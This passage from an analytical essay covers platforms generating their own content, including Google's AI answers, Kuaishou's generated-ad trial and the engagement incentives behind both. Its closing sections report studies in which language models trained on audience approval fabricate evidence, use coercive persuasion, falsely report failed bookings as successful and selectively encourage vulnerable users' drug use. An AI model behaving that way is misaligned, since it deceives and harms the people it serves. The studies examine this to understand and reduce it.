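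None of this establishes that Vibes makes money. Meta reports all of its apps as a single segment, so it could keep running a feed at a loss without the loss showing in its accounts. Meta also launches many products. By December 1, 2026, it had announced its twelfth new app of the year, a guide to local events (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta announces 12th new app of 2026*). A company that tries so many products needs much less conviction to keep a small feed running than OpenAI would have needed to keep Sora.

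### Google's answers above the links

In May 2024 Google began showing American users AI Overviews, generated summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. By July 2025 the feature had two billion monthly users worldwide, by Google's count. The summaries draw on publishers' pages and link to some of them.

By answering searches itself, Google keeps readers who would otherwise have left for a publisher's site, and it can show them ads beside the answer. It may also keep people who would otherwise have asked a chatbot. It doesn't save on payments to publishers, because it had always sent them visits instead of money. Google also sells ads on many publishers' pages, and it loses its cut when fewer people visit them.

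In March 2025, the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 consenting American adults. Of their roughly 69,000 Google searches, 18% produced a generated summary. People clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits to results pages without a summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

The summaries can't have caused all of the halving. Google shows them more often for long queries phrased as questions, and someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound might not have clicked anything even without a summary. Google objected that Pew's method was flawed and its sample of queries unrepresentative. But Pew's data came from real people searching for their own purposes, which is not true of most measurements.

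The search-marketing company Ahrefs tried to remove that bias by looking at changes over time. It took 300,000 keywords that people use to find information, half of which triggered summaries, and tracked how often searchers clicked the top result between March 2024 and March 2025. That rate fell from 7.3% to 2.6% for keywords with summaries and from 5.6% to 3.1% for the others. If the first rate had fallen in the same proportion as the second, it would have been about 4%, so the summaries seem to have removed about a third of the remaining clicks. Ahrefs repeated the analysis with data from December 2025 and estimated the loss at 58%.

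This comparison uses the same difference-in-differences reasoning as the art-site studies and has a similar weakness. Google decides which keywords get a summary, and it presumably chooses those it can answer well, where clicks may have been falling faster anyway. Ahrefs also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells tools to people who worry about their search rankings.

Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan used a cleaner comparison in a 2026 study of Wikipedia. Because Google introduced the summaries in English before Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, they compared traffic to English articles with traffic to the same articles in those languages, using about 161,000 pairs. Exposure to the summaries cut daily traffic to the English articles by about 15%. The loss was largest for articles on culture and much smaller for those on science and technology, perhaps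 because a short answer is more often enough for readers interested in culture.

The 15% drop is in all traffic, including readers who never used Google, so visits from search presumably fell by more. This is the most credible of the three causal estimates, but Wikipedia is the least typical case because it sells no ads and many of its readers look up single facts.

Google disputes that the overall effect is large. In August 2025 Liz Reid, who runs its search business, wrote that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the year and that their quality had risen. Total clicks could stay stable while clicks per search fell if people searched more, and Google has said that in its largest markets the summaries increased usage by more than 10% for the kinds of queries that show them. It has not released the data behind either statement. Even if the total is stable, a publisher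 whose share of it fell would get fewer clicks.

In Pew's records, people ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one. Many apparently read the answer and stopped, so the immediate gain in attention for Google may be small. Any substantial gain would come later, if people who got a quick answer also ask Google their next question.

Regulators have focused on the terms platforms offer publishers. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google uses publishers' pages in its answers without appropriate compensation, and whether publishers can refuse without losing their place in search. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had already found that Google held a special position of market power in search. In January 2026 it proposed that Google let publishers keep their pages out of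 the summaries while staying in the ordinary results. Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone*, sued Google in the United States over the same practice in September 2025.

A right to refuse may help publishers less than they hope because, as in Keinan and Ben-Porat's model, it does little for anyone who supplies only a small part of the total. If a newspaper withholds its report of a football match, the platform loses almost nothing as long as another paper's report is available. Publishers that have exclusive reporting or are large enough to negotiate are in a better position.

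### What a producer has to answer for

A platform that produces a video pays to make it, check it and sometimes defend it in court, on top of the storage and delivery costs that any host pays.

In the United States, a host's main protection is Section 230, a 1996 law under which an online service is not treated as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider." A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Someone defamed in a user's video can therefore sue the user but usually not the site. If the site's own model writes the defamatory sentence, however, the site appears to be at least partly responsible for creating it, so Section 230 as worded seems not to protect the site.

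A company might argue that the user who typed the prompt supplied the information. This argument has some force for a video feed if the user asked for the defamatory scene in detail. It is much weaker for a search answer, because a person who asks Google whether a local builder is reliable hasn't supplied a false claim that the builder is being sued. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 over a similar answer, which wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Even if Section 230 doesn't protect the platform, the person suing must still prove defamation.

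In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Anderson v. TikTok* that the videos TikTok's recommender chose to promote were the company's own speech, and so were not protected by Section 230. Other courts have disagreed. If more courts adopted this view, hosts would lose some of their legal advantage over producers, and generating content would look less risky by comparison.

Copyright has separate rules, because Section 230 doesn't cover it. Under a 1998 law written for material that users store on a service, a host that removes infringing uploads when notified can usually avoid damages. A company whose model drew the infringing picture can't easily use that protection. Altman told Stratechery that rights holders react much more strongly to video than to still images, and that most of those he had spoken to wanted their characters in the app, with tighter restrictions. OpenAI then agreed to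 license more than 200 characters from Disney, which was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The deal ended when the app did, and Axios reports that no money had changed hands.

The most visible disputes were over the use of people's likenesses. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) set out consent rules for putting a real person in a video, blocks on public figures, visible watermarks, and automatic checks of prompts, video frames and speech. These measures left room for videos of dead people, who could not consent, and users made videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and Mister Rogers. AP reports that OpenAI restricted such videos only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union.

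OpenAI pointed out that because its app generated every post, it could block a harmful video before it was made, while a host sees an upload only afterward. But a company that inspects each request will find it harder to argue that it didn't know what its system was making.

### Why an existing audience matters

Sora tested Hagiu and Spulber's idea that a new platform can use its own content to draw viewers before any creators have joined. The app reached the top of the App Store but couldn't keep its viewers. Nothing made it hard to leave, since people could post Sora clips wherever their friends already were. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026) argues that people watched AI videos on Instagram and TikTok, which had billions of users, and that the videos went viral there. OpenAI was therefore paying to make clips that kept viewers on other companies' platforms.

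Sacra also points out that ByteDance, Google and Kuaishou each own both a leading video model and a large video platform. The platforms supply new footage and records of how people react to it, which OpenAI had to seek through deals like the one with Disney. Soon after the launch, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* that TikTok is so much cheaper to run than Sora that it can stay free for everyone and still pay its creators.

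Google and Meta already had an audience, so they didn't have to persuade anyone to try a new service. Google's summaries reach people who were going to search anyway, and Meta's Vibes reaches people who open an app to use its chatbot. Each company could also spread the cost of its models over products that already made money.

The companies also differ in ways other than audience size. OpenAI was short of chips and had better uses for them. A text summary costs far less than a video and answers a question somebody has asked. Publishers can't leave Google as easily as users could leave Sora for other apps. Any of these differences could explain the outcomes as well as audience size does. Vibes is the closest to a fair comparison with Sora because it offered the same kind of content at the same time, but Meta has never shown whether it attracts enough viewing to justify its cost.

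The three launches also leave out YouTube, where the saving would be largest. Sora had no paid creators to replace, Meta pays its creators a small fraction of what it earns, and Google sent publishers visits rather than money. YouTube has the audience and a parent company with a leading video model, and it must give creators about half of the advertising revenue from the videos it pays for. So far it has mostly given its generators to creators, through tools such as Dream Track, and it still pays creators their share when they use these tools.

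## A live advertising trial of videos generated from viewer data

Kuaishou has gone further than YouTube, though only with advertisements. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts what a viewer wants to see and generates an ad to match. Most of the authors work for Kuaishou, which tested the system on its own short-video app and found that advertising revenue rose.

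An ordinary recommender can only show a viewer the closest existing ad, even if she would respond to one that nobody has filmed. Kuaishou built its system to generate that ad.

### From a viewer's history to a video

To describe videos compactly, the system first uses an AI model that processes pictures and text to turn each existing video into two lists of numbers, one for its content, such as the subject, and one for its style, such as rhythm and atmosphere. It then replaces each list with a few codes. The first code is the position of the closest match in a table of 8,192 typical lists. The next is the position of the closest match, in another table of the same size, to whatever the first match missed. Each further code makes the description more precise.

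A prediction model then expresses a viewer's interests in the same codes. It uses the viewer's age, gender, region, device and past behavior on the app to produce the codes one at a time, much as a chatbot produces words. This takes about a tenth of a second. Kuaishou's previous system also predicted codes, but used them only to look up existing ads.

Next, a script model turns the predicted codes into a shooting script that sets out the scenes, camera movements, pacing and style. For an ad, it also receives information about the product. The model was trained to imitate scripts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for existing videos.

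Three AI agents (programs in which a language model plans a task and calls on other software to do it) produce the video from the script. One plans the pictures, one adds speech and music, and one adds subtitles, effects and the prompt to buy. All three use the same language model with different instructions, and they can revise the video at most twice. In the paper's example, the viewer is a woman aged 25 to 34 interested in baby care, household essentials and good value, and the system makes her an ad on those themes.

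The agents take about three minutes to make each video, which is too long to make someone scrolling through a feed wait. Making one video a day for each of 400 million users would also require more than 800,000 copies of the production line running continuously. Kuaishou therefore generates videos in the background and stores them by code, so that everyone with the same predicted codes can get the same video.

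If a stored video matches a viewer's content codes but not her style codes, she sees that video, and the system queues the missing style, with the most requested styles first. If nothing matches the content, she sees the video with the nearest codes, and the system queues a better match. The viewer whose interests prompted a new ad therefore doesn't see it right away, and may never see it.

"Personalized" here means made for a group of people with similar predictions. A clip made for one viewer can hardly pay for itself under the break-even rule. Finer codes would fit each viewer better but spread the cost of each video over fewer people.

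### What the training rewards

Kuaishou trains the models with reinforcement learning, scoring several versions of each output. The score is

R = R_feedback − Σ λ_c · max(0, τ_c − R_c).

R_feedback measures the audience's response, including recorded clicks, likes, saves and purchases. These are rare and often arrive late, so Kuaishou adds the engagement its existing ranking models predict for the video.

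The sum covers two constraints c, video quality and "interest alignment." R_c is a video's score on a constraint, τ_c is the minimum score Kuaishou wants, and λ_c sets the penalty for falling short. The penalty grows automatically while videos miss the minimum and shrinks once they meet it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the minimum quality is 0.7, the penalty weight is 2, and all three videos below meet the alignment minimum.

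| Video | Audience response | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Video A loses because its quality is below the minimum. Video C is much better made than B, but quality above the minimum doesn't count, so B wins on audience response. The minimum is fairly demanding for the agents. Kuaishou sets it 1.1 standard deviations above the average score of the same model before reinforcement learning. If that earlier model's scores followed a bell curve, about 86% of its videos would fall below the minimum.

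Interest alignment measures how well an ad matches the system's own prediction of the viewer's interests, so it doesn't protect the viewer when that prediction is wrong. One part compares the script with the predicted codes, and another compares the finished video with them. If the prediction model wrongly identifies a woman as a new mother because she once bought a present for a friend's baby, a diaper ad gets full marks for alignment.

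The prediction also comes from a system built to sell advertising. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the retrieval system that Kuaishou used as the trial's baseline. Its training gives more weight to users with a higher long-term advertising value, and more weight to purchases than to clicks. The new prediction model has a similar architecture. If Kuaishou weights that model's training data the same way, its predictions of people's interests will lean toward what lucrative customers buy.

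The formula doesn't measure whether viewers, after thinking it over, were glad to have seen the ad or benefited from it. Purchases come closest, since people usually think more before paying than before tapping a like button, but the formula doesn't subtract anything for returns or regretted purchases.

The quality scores don't fill this gap, because they cover how the video looks, whether speech and music fit the pictures, and whether subtitles and effects are well made. In a comparison Kuaishou ran, human judges preferred the agents' videos 53% of the time and those from an older production process 34%. The 20 judges were engineers, product managers, advertising clients and others with similar backgrounds, so their preferences are weak evidence of what viewers want. AI judges favored the agents' videos by a much wider margin, 70% to 29%.

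Another risk of using predicted engagement as a reward is that a generator can raise its score by making ads that the ranking model wrongly predicts people will respond to, instead of ads they do respond to. Training on real responses also has harmful side effects, which experiments in the next section examine.

### What the trial measured

Kuaishou compared advertising revenue under four systems. The oldest is a conventional recommender that scores existing ads. The others add code-based retrieval, then the new content and style codes, and finally generated video.

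| System | Revenue compared with the oldest system | Revenue compared with code-based retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Code-based retrieval of existing ads | +3.53% | – |
| The same, with the new codes | +4.46% | +0.90% |
| Full system with generated videos | +5.46% | +1.87% |

The new codes account for almost half of the 1.87% gain, although that version of the system still showed only existing ads. Everything else adds a gain of about 0.96% (1.0546 / 1.0446 ≈ 1.0096).

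Cheng and colleagues attribute the whole 1.87% to personalized video generation, but their table contradicts this. Even the 0.96% may not all come from generation, because the full system also added reinforcement learning, which Kuaishou applied to the prediction model as well as to the script model and the agents. Better predictions would raise revenue even with existing ads. To isolate the effect of generated video, Kuaishou would have needed a group of viewers who got the retrained prediction model but no generated ads.

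The gain per generated ad could still be large. The 0.96% gain is an average over all advertising revenue, and the paper doesn't give the share of ads that were generated. If generated videos made up a tenth of ad views and produced the entire gain, each generated view earned about 10% more than the view it replaced. If they made up half, each earned about 2% more.

Advertisers pay to make the ads on Kuaishou, so the platform saves nothing when a generated ad replaces a human-made one. Its gain has to come from higher revenue per view. The people who lose work are those the advertisers would have hired. An ad only has to do better than other ads, which helps explain how generated ads can succeed on a short-video app even though viewers generally prefer human-made videos.

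The paper omits the trial's length, share of traffic and margin of error, which are standard details for a test of this kind. *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports later tests on the same advertising platform, in which each version got 5% of traffic for seven days and every reported gain was statistically significant. If the earlier trial was similar, it lasted about a week, which is long enough to count purchases but too short to detect viewers tiring of the ads or using the app less.

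A trial like this can also exaggerate the gain because advertisers have limited budgets. If ads work better on viewers in the test group, advertisers may spend their budgets faster there and have less left for the comparison group. Part of the measured gain would then disappear once every viewer got the new system.

Kuaishou's advertising revenue was 17.9 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, according to 罗 (2026), *快手三季度亏损近10亿*. A gain of 0.96% on all of it would be roughly 170 million yuan a quarter, before the cost of making the videos, which the trial paper doesn't report. Advertising revenue fell by 11.1% from a year earlier, or about 2.2 billion yuan, which Kuaishou blamed on weak consumer spending and competition in online shopping. The average time each user spent on the app also fell. These declines don't contradict the trial, which compared viewers over the same period, but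 the fall in advertising revenue was more than ten times larger than the effect the trial found.

Kuaishou has since described something similar as part of its commercial service. 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026) reports that Kuaishou's tool for AI-made ads now uses signals of viewers' interests and generates new material when the existing library doesn't cover those interests. According to 每经网's *快手三季报B面* (2026), daily spending on AI-generated short-video ads rose 20% in a year when the company's total advertising revenue fell. Advertisers evidently find these ads worth buying, though they may like the low production cost as much as the results.

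### Other generators trained on audience response

Meta did this with text two years earlier. Its advertising software suggests rewordings of an advertiser's text, and *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained the model behind it, AdLlama, on clicks. Advertisers had often tested several texts with the same picture and target audience. The researchers used these tests to train a scoring model to predict which of two texts would get the higher click rate, and then trained AdLlama to write texts that scored well.

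They had to add a length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long. They would have preferred to train on purchases, but purchases were too rare to give a clear signal, so they used clicks as a proxy.

Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 with about 35,000 American advertisers, half of whom used a model that only imitated good ads. Advertisers who had AdLlama got a 6.7% higher click rate, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The margin of error for that increase runs from less than 1% to about 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. These advertisers also used 18.5% more variations of their ads.

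This model's text ran only if the advertiser chose it, so an advertiser who cares about tone or honesty can reject a suggestion that would get more clicks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their training ignored creativity, the advertiser's instructions on tone, and the variety of ads across the platform.

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has applied the same idea to video. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides how to turn an advertiser's material into a video, for example by re-editing existing footage or generating new scenes, and then writes the instructions for the video software. To collect training data, ByteDance set aside some of its traffic and showed viewers one of 12 generated videos for a product at random. Among the videos in each group with at least 1,000 views, the one with the highest click rate became an example to imitate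 and the one with the lowest became an example to avoid.

Much of the difference between the best and worst videos is probably luck. If all 12 had a true click rate of 3% and exactly 1,000 views each, chance alone would typically put the best near 3.9% and the worst near 2.1%. That may be one reason the scoring model picked the winner only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers partly blame the model's lack of information about individual viewers.

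ByteDance trained a second scoring model on human judgments based on standards that its advertising experts had written to catch faults such as clickbait and visual glitches. The model matched the human judgments 69.5% of the time but picked the video with more clicks only 53.3% of the time, so a video's quality by these standards was almost unrelated to its clicks.

Training on clicks alone didn't make the videos worse. The click-trained system beat the starting version in 61% of comparisons on predicted clicks and 52% on human standards. Training on both scores kept the win rate on clicks at about 61% and raised the one on human standards to 56%. ByteDance therefore gave up very few clicks by also training for quality, at least according to the scoring models. Those models also supplied the training rewards, so they may make the result look better than it is.

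In live tests on TikTok, the reward-trained system got 2.7% more clicks per view than the version without reward training, and 2.6% more purchases or other conversions per click. Together, these gains would raise the value of conversions to advertisers by only about 5.4%, but it rose 9.6%. To explain the difference, the researchers suggest that advertisers who bid more also supply better material for the videos.

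Two other papers suggest where the method could go next. *PushDualGen* (2026) describes a Kuaishou model that chooses a video for a user and writes the notification inviting her to watch it. Kuaishou trained the model on records of which notifications people had clicked, and tested it for 14 days on about 150 million users, half of whom got the new system. *NextAds* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes ads that change each time the same person sees them. One ad might suggest a need, the next show more uses for the product, and a later one press for the sale. The paper presents demonstrations and small benchmarks but no working service.

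| System | What it makes | Response used | Other aims | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues (Kuaishou) | Video ads | Clicks, likes, saves, purchases, predicted engagement | Video quality, fit with predicted interest | Live trial in the advertising system |
| Jiang and colleagues (Meta) | Ad text | Clicks | Short text | Deployed; advertisers choose the text |
| Bu and colleagues (ByteDance) | Video ads | Clicks | Experts' quality standards | Live trial on TikTok |
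| *PushDualGen* (Kuaishou) | Notifications | Clicks | – | Live trial |
| Xu and colleagues | Video ads | Viewing time, purchases | Safety, privacy, fairness, copyright | Proposal |

Company staff wrote the papers on all four systems that have reached real users, and each company had a reason to publish a success. None of the live results covers more than ten weeks or reports whether the people who saw the material were better off. Of the five, only the proposal includes deception in its stated checks, though the companies may screen ads for it separately.

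### If the method moved to ordinary posts

Kuaishou's system could already generate ordinary posts. Cheng and colleagues explain that when there is no product to promote, the script model works without product information. The codes alone would then determine the video's subject. Unlike an ad, which has to feature a real product that somebody wants to sell, an ordinary post would be based entirely on a guess about what the viewer will respond to.

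The reward would probably change as well, because ordinary posts rarely lead to a purchase. The remaining signals, such as clicks, likes and viewing time, are weaker evidence of whether people valued what they saw. Kuaishou might choose viewing time, since 第一财经 reports as an achievement that a new ranking system has increased the time people spend watching short videos. A generator trained on that measure would learn to make videos that are hard to stop watching.

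Nobody outside the platform would have a reason to object to a generated post, so any objection would have to come from someone the platform appoints. By contrast, an advertiser will stop paying for ads that attract clicks but no sales, and an advertiser on Facebook can reject text that sounds wrong. A human creator may refuse to make a kind of video that would do well.

The financial risk would be greater too. People open the app for the ordinary videos, so if generated posts drove some viewers away, the platform would lose the revenue from every ad they would have seen. A short trial that measures revenue per viewer could show a gain while that loss was still growing. Advertising trials face much less of this risk because the rest of the feed stays the same.

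The stored videos would also be harder to reuse. Advertisers often want the same person to see an ad several times, but hardly anyone wants to see the same post again. A viewer who watches 200 clips a day would need 200 new ones tomorrow, so the platform would have to generate far more videos or match them less closely to her interests. If the platform shares revenue with creators, the saving on their pay would help to cover the cost of generating more videos, but there is no such saving with ads.

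Finally, the system would increasingly learn from reactions to its own output. The prediction model learns from what people clicked and watched, and the codes come from existing videos. If most of those videos were generated, a viewer who might have loved woodworking videos but had never seen one would have no viewing history that showed that interest. Recommenders already have this problem, but human creators keep uploading videos that nobody predicted, and some of those find an audience.

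## What the system optimizes without human creators

A person who uploads a video that no recommender would have predicted usually has reasons of her own. She may love the subject, want other woodworkers to respect her, or refuse to fake a result. These reasons fit into the arithmetic of the earlier sections as one extra term. Suppose a creator chooses content x to maximize

s·r·E(x) + m(x) − k(x).

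Here E(x) is the engagement that x draws, r is the revenue from each unit of engagement, s is the creator's share and k(x) is the cost of her effort. The term m(x) is the value, in money, that she places on x for reasons other than pay. It is negative for anything she would be ashamed to publish. A platform that owns its generator chooses x to maximize

r·E(x) − c(x),

where c(x) is the cost of generation. It does so within whatever limits the platform, its advertisers or the law set.

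In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a video about back pain earns $2 per thousand views, and its creator gets 45% of that. Any version takes her $50 worth of work, while a generated version costs $1.

| Version | Views | Creator's pay | Her own view of it, m(x) | Creator's total | Platform's profit if it generates the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100,000 | $90 | $0 | $40 | $199 |
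| Exaggerated | 130,000 | $117 | −$20 | $47 | $259 |
| Invented cure | 150,000 | $135 | −$50 | $35 | $299 |

The creator exaggerates but doesn't invent a cure, while the platform does best with the invented cure. The platform's lack of scruples is only part of the reason. If its managers felt the same $50 of discomfort, the invented cure would still be worth more to the platform, at $249 against $239 for the exaggerated version. Moving from honesty to invention gains the creator only $45 in pay, but it gains the platform $100. A revenue share therefore weakens the incentive to pursue engagement for the person who decides what to make, whereas a platform that generates its own videos has the full incentive.

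A platform that hosts other people's videos would also earn more from a video about an invented cure, and its recommender would promote one if somebody uploaded it, but a creator has to be willing to make it. Creators can also leave, as some did on Lofter and DeviantArt.

The argument assumes that people want many different things, so that what they make doesn't all lean in one direction. It doesn't assume that creators are good. A propagandist also has a large m(x), as does a man who makes videos to humiliate his former wife. Replacing human creators with a generator optimized only for revenue would remove these aims from the feed, along with the woodworker's.

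### Creators who already chase engagement

Content farms behave as if m(x) were zero, and many respectable channels do too, much of the time. If most creators behave this way, replacing them changes little.

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model a platform where each creator gains 1 when the recommender shows her work to a viewer, pays the cost of making it, and cares about nothing else. She can put effort into quality, which viewers like, or into tricks such as a misleading headline, which viewers dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so at a lower cost. The recommender shows viewers the most engaging item that is still worth their time, and they skip anything that isn't.

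In a simplified version, a viewer's benefit from a video is 1 + quality − tricks, engagement is quality + tricks, and tricks cost nothing. A creator with quality 1 adds 2 units of tricks, because with fewer she could lose the top spot to a rival and with more the viewer would leave. Her video gets an engagement of 3 and gives the viewer zero benefit. A creator with quality 0 can add only 1 unit. The best videos therefore have the most clickbait, because viewers tolerate more tricks when quality is higher. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality and tricks rise together, and they found the same pattern in Twitter data.

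If the recommender chose videos at random, creators would gain nothing from tricks or quality, and could post plain videos worth 1 to each viewer. Viewers would be better off than under engagement ranking, an outcome that Immorlica and colleagues prove is possible.

Making tricks require more resources can also lower the quality that viewers see. No creator will spend more than the 1 she stands to win. When tricks require no resources, she can spend all of it on quality. If a unit of tricks requires half as much as a unit of quality, the most she can produce is a third of a unit of quality with four thirds of a unit of tricks.

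A generator that maximized engagement would go as far as these creators do, to the point where the viewer is about to leave. With either, her only protection is that she can stop watching. The loss from replacing human creators therefore depends on how much viewing goes to creators whose own aims restrain them or lead them to subjects that pay badly. Nobody seems to have measured that. Studies of art sites found that creators care about more than pay, but didn't test whether this made the work better for its audience.

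Another objection is that people still write the prompts. On Sora and Vibes, every clip began with somebody's idea, and the tools take so little effort that people who could never have made a video now can. The objection is a good one for those apps, whose users made jokes for a few friends, which is m(x) with hardly any engagement. The objection doesn't apply to a system like Kuaishou's, in which nobody writes a prompt.

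### Why people watch more than they want to

Engagement can be a harmful target because people sometimes watch things they aren't glad to have watched. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that she loves chips and refills the bowl, while she hopes someone will take it away.

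Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and treats the thoughtful self's wishes as what she really wants. Each item in a feed gives the thoughtful self an average benefit v, and takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that she still wants more. Separately, there is a probability p that the item hooks the impulsive self, which moves on to the next one without asking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness." The expected number of items in a session is

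1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the user's expected benefit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first part of each formula covers the items she wanted, and the second covers those she watched because she couldn't stop. Each item in the second group reduces her benefit by W. If her total benefit would be negative, she stays away altogether.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, so that she wants ten items and gains half a unit from each.

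| Feed | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Not moreish (p = 0) | 10 | 5 |
| Fairly moreish (p = 0.5) | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish (p = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still (p = 0.85) | 0, because she stays away | 0 |
| Not moreish, but she wants 14 items | 14 | 7 |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of 14 items, but one gives the user seven times the benefit of the other. A platform that records only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps raising p because sessions are getting longer, they reach 15 items with no benefit to the user, and then she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues relate this to the heavy user who suddenly deletes her account.

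The platform in the model tries to make users happy but fails because it assumes their behavior reflects what they want. If more gripping videos are also more enjoyable, increasing their moreishness helps the user up to a point, after which engagement keeps rising but her benefit falls.

*Digital Addiction* (2022), a field experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, found evidence that the impulsive self matters. The economists paid some Americans to use their phones less and let others set limits on their own screen time. Many people who could set limits did so and cut their use, which someone already watching as much as she wants would have little reason to do. The economists estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

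A platform that relies on human creators can raise p only by choosing among the videos they make. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote that imagining a host who could bioengineer chips to maximize a guest's consumption would begin to stretch their metaphor, but that choosing from an ocean of content already came close. A platform with a generator comes closer, since it can make new videos designed to raise p.

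### Language models trained to win an audience

Experiments with language models give some idea of what a generator learns when it is trained only for audience approval. In El and Zou (2025), *Moloch's Bargain*, two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful. The models wrote two versions for each item, and another language model simulated 20 people who picked the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. In a second training method, the models also learned to predict what the audience would say about each version.

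Training made the messages more popular. The biggest gain was in social media posts, where Qwen's trained version beat the original in 57.5% of contests. El and Zou then had a third model check 1,024 new messages per task for harmful content. The table gives the share that model flagged before and after the second kind of training.

| Harm | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
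| Campaign statement contains disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Campaign statement is populist | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Post contains disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Post encourages unsafe behavior | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most rose only slightly. Qwen's 40% increase in misleading sales pitches amounts to about four more per thousand. The one large change was in Qwen's posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 per thousand. The same training made Llama's posts more accurate. The headline figures also make the trade-off look more direct than it was. For elections, El and Zou pair a 4.9-point gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain is Llama's and the rise is Qwen's, under a different training method.

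They repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, income and similar facts. Misleading pitches and populism rose again, by 18% and 19% on average. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The gain in popularity seems to carry over to people, at least for sales. Human judges preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

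A simulated audience can't look anything up, so it may reward a confident made-up claim that a real customer might catch. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) made such claims easier to count by using cases with a fixed list of evidence. Their models played the prosecutor in cases drawn from London criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913, and had three turns to persuade a juror played by another model. The only substantial reward was the change in the juror's belief that the accused was guilty.

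The smaller model moved the belief of a juror who began at 10% by 49 percentage points before training and 86 points after. The number of facts it made up rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also began using coercive language, such as urging the juror to update his belief. Honest methods, including logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication, so training strengthened any method that changed the juror's belief.

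Deliberate lying doesn't explain all of it. As training progressed, the models more often accepted their own made-up claims as true when Wei and colleagues asked whether those claims were in the evidence. But a model that learned to spot fabrications almost perfectly still used as many forbidden tactics as before. Telling the models which tactics were forbidden helped at first, but the effect wore off during training.

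A penalty in the reward worked better. Subtracting 0.3 for each forbidden tactic cut their use by more than half, but training then improved persuasion less. Without the penalty, training raised the change in belief by about three quarters for the smaller model and more than doubled it for the larger. With the penalty, the gain was only about a quarter for each. Starting from honest examples written by a stronger model recovered part of the lost persuasion. A platform's rule against deception therefore probably has to be part of the objective, where it reduces engagement somewhat. Kuaishou's published reward has no penalty for misleading the viewer.

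Training on a commercial goal doesn't always produce lies. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test in which a customer-service model first has to show that it knows what a customer is owed, such as a refund to her card. It then talks to her under pressure to save the company money, and the researchers count only claims that contradict what it knew. Training for honesty reduced these lies, and no reward that favored the company increased them by more than chance would explain. Counting only knowing lies may partly explain why the results differ from those of the trial experiment, where the model had stopped recognizing many of the prosecutor's inventions as false.

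There is fairly good evidence that training a text model on approval alone can make it less honest, but poor evidence on how much. All three experiments used simulated audiences, and the two that found an increase in dishonesty trained small models. None of them measured whether a platform's feed of such output would mislead people more than the human-made feed it replaced.

### Training on users who are easy to please

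Average user ratings can hide harm to particular users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users couldn't see that a booking had failed, and the chatbot learned to say it had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement for a bad habit such as drug use and gave a thumbs-up when they got it, so the chatbot learned to encourage the habit.

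Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users easy to please in this way. Even when that group was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them from hints in their background and encouraged them, while behaving properly with everyone else. The trained models scored close to the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

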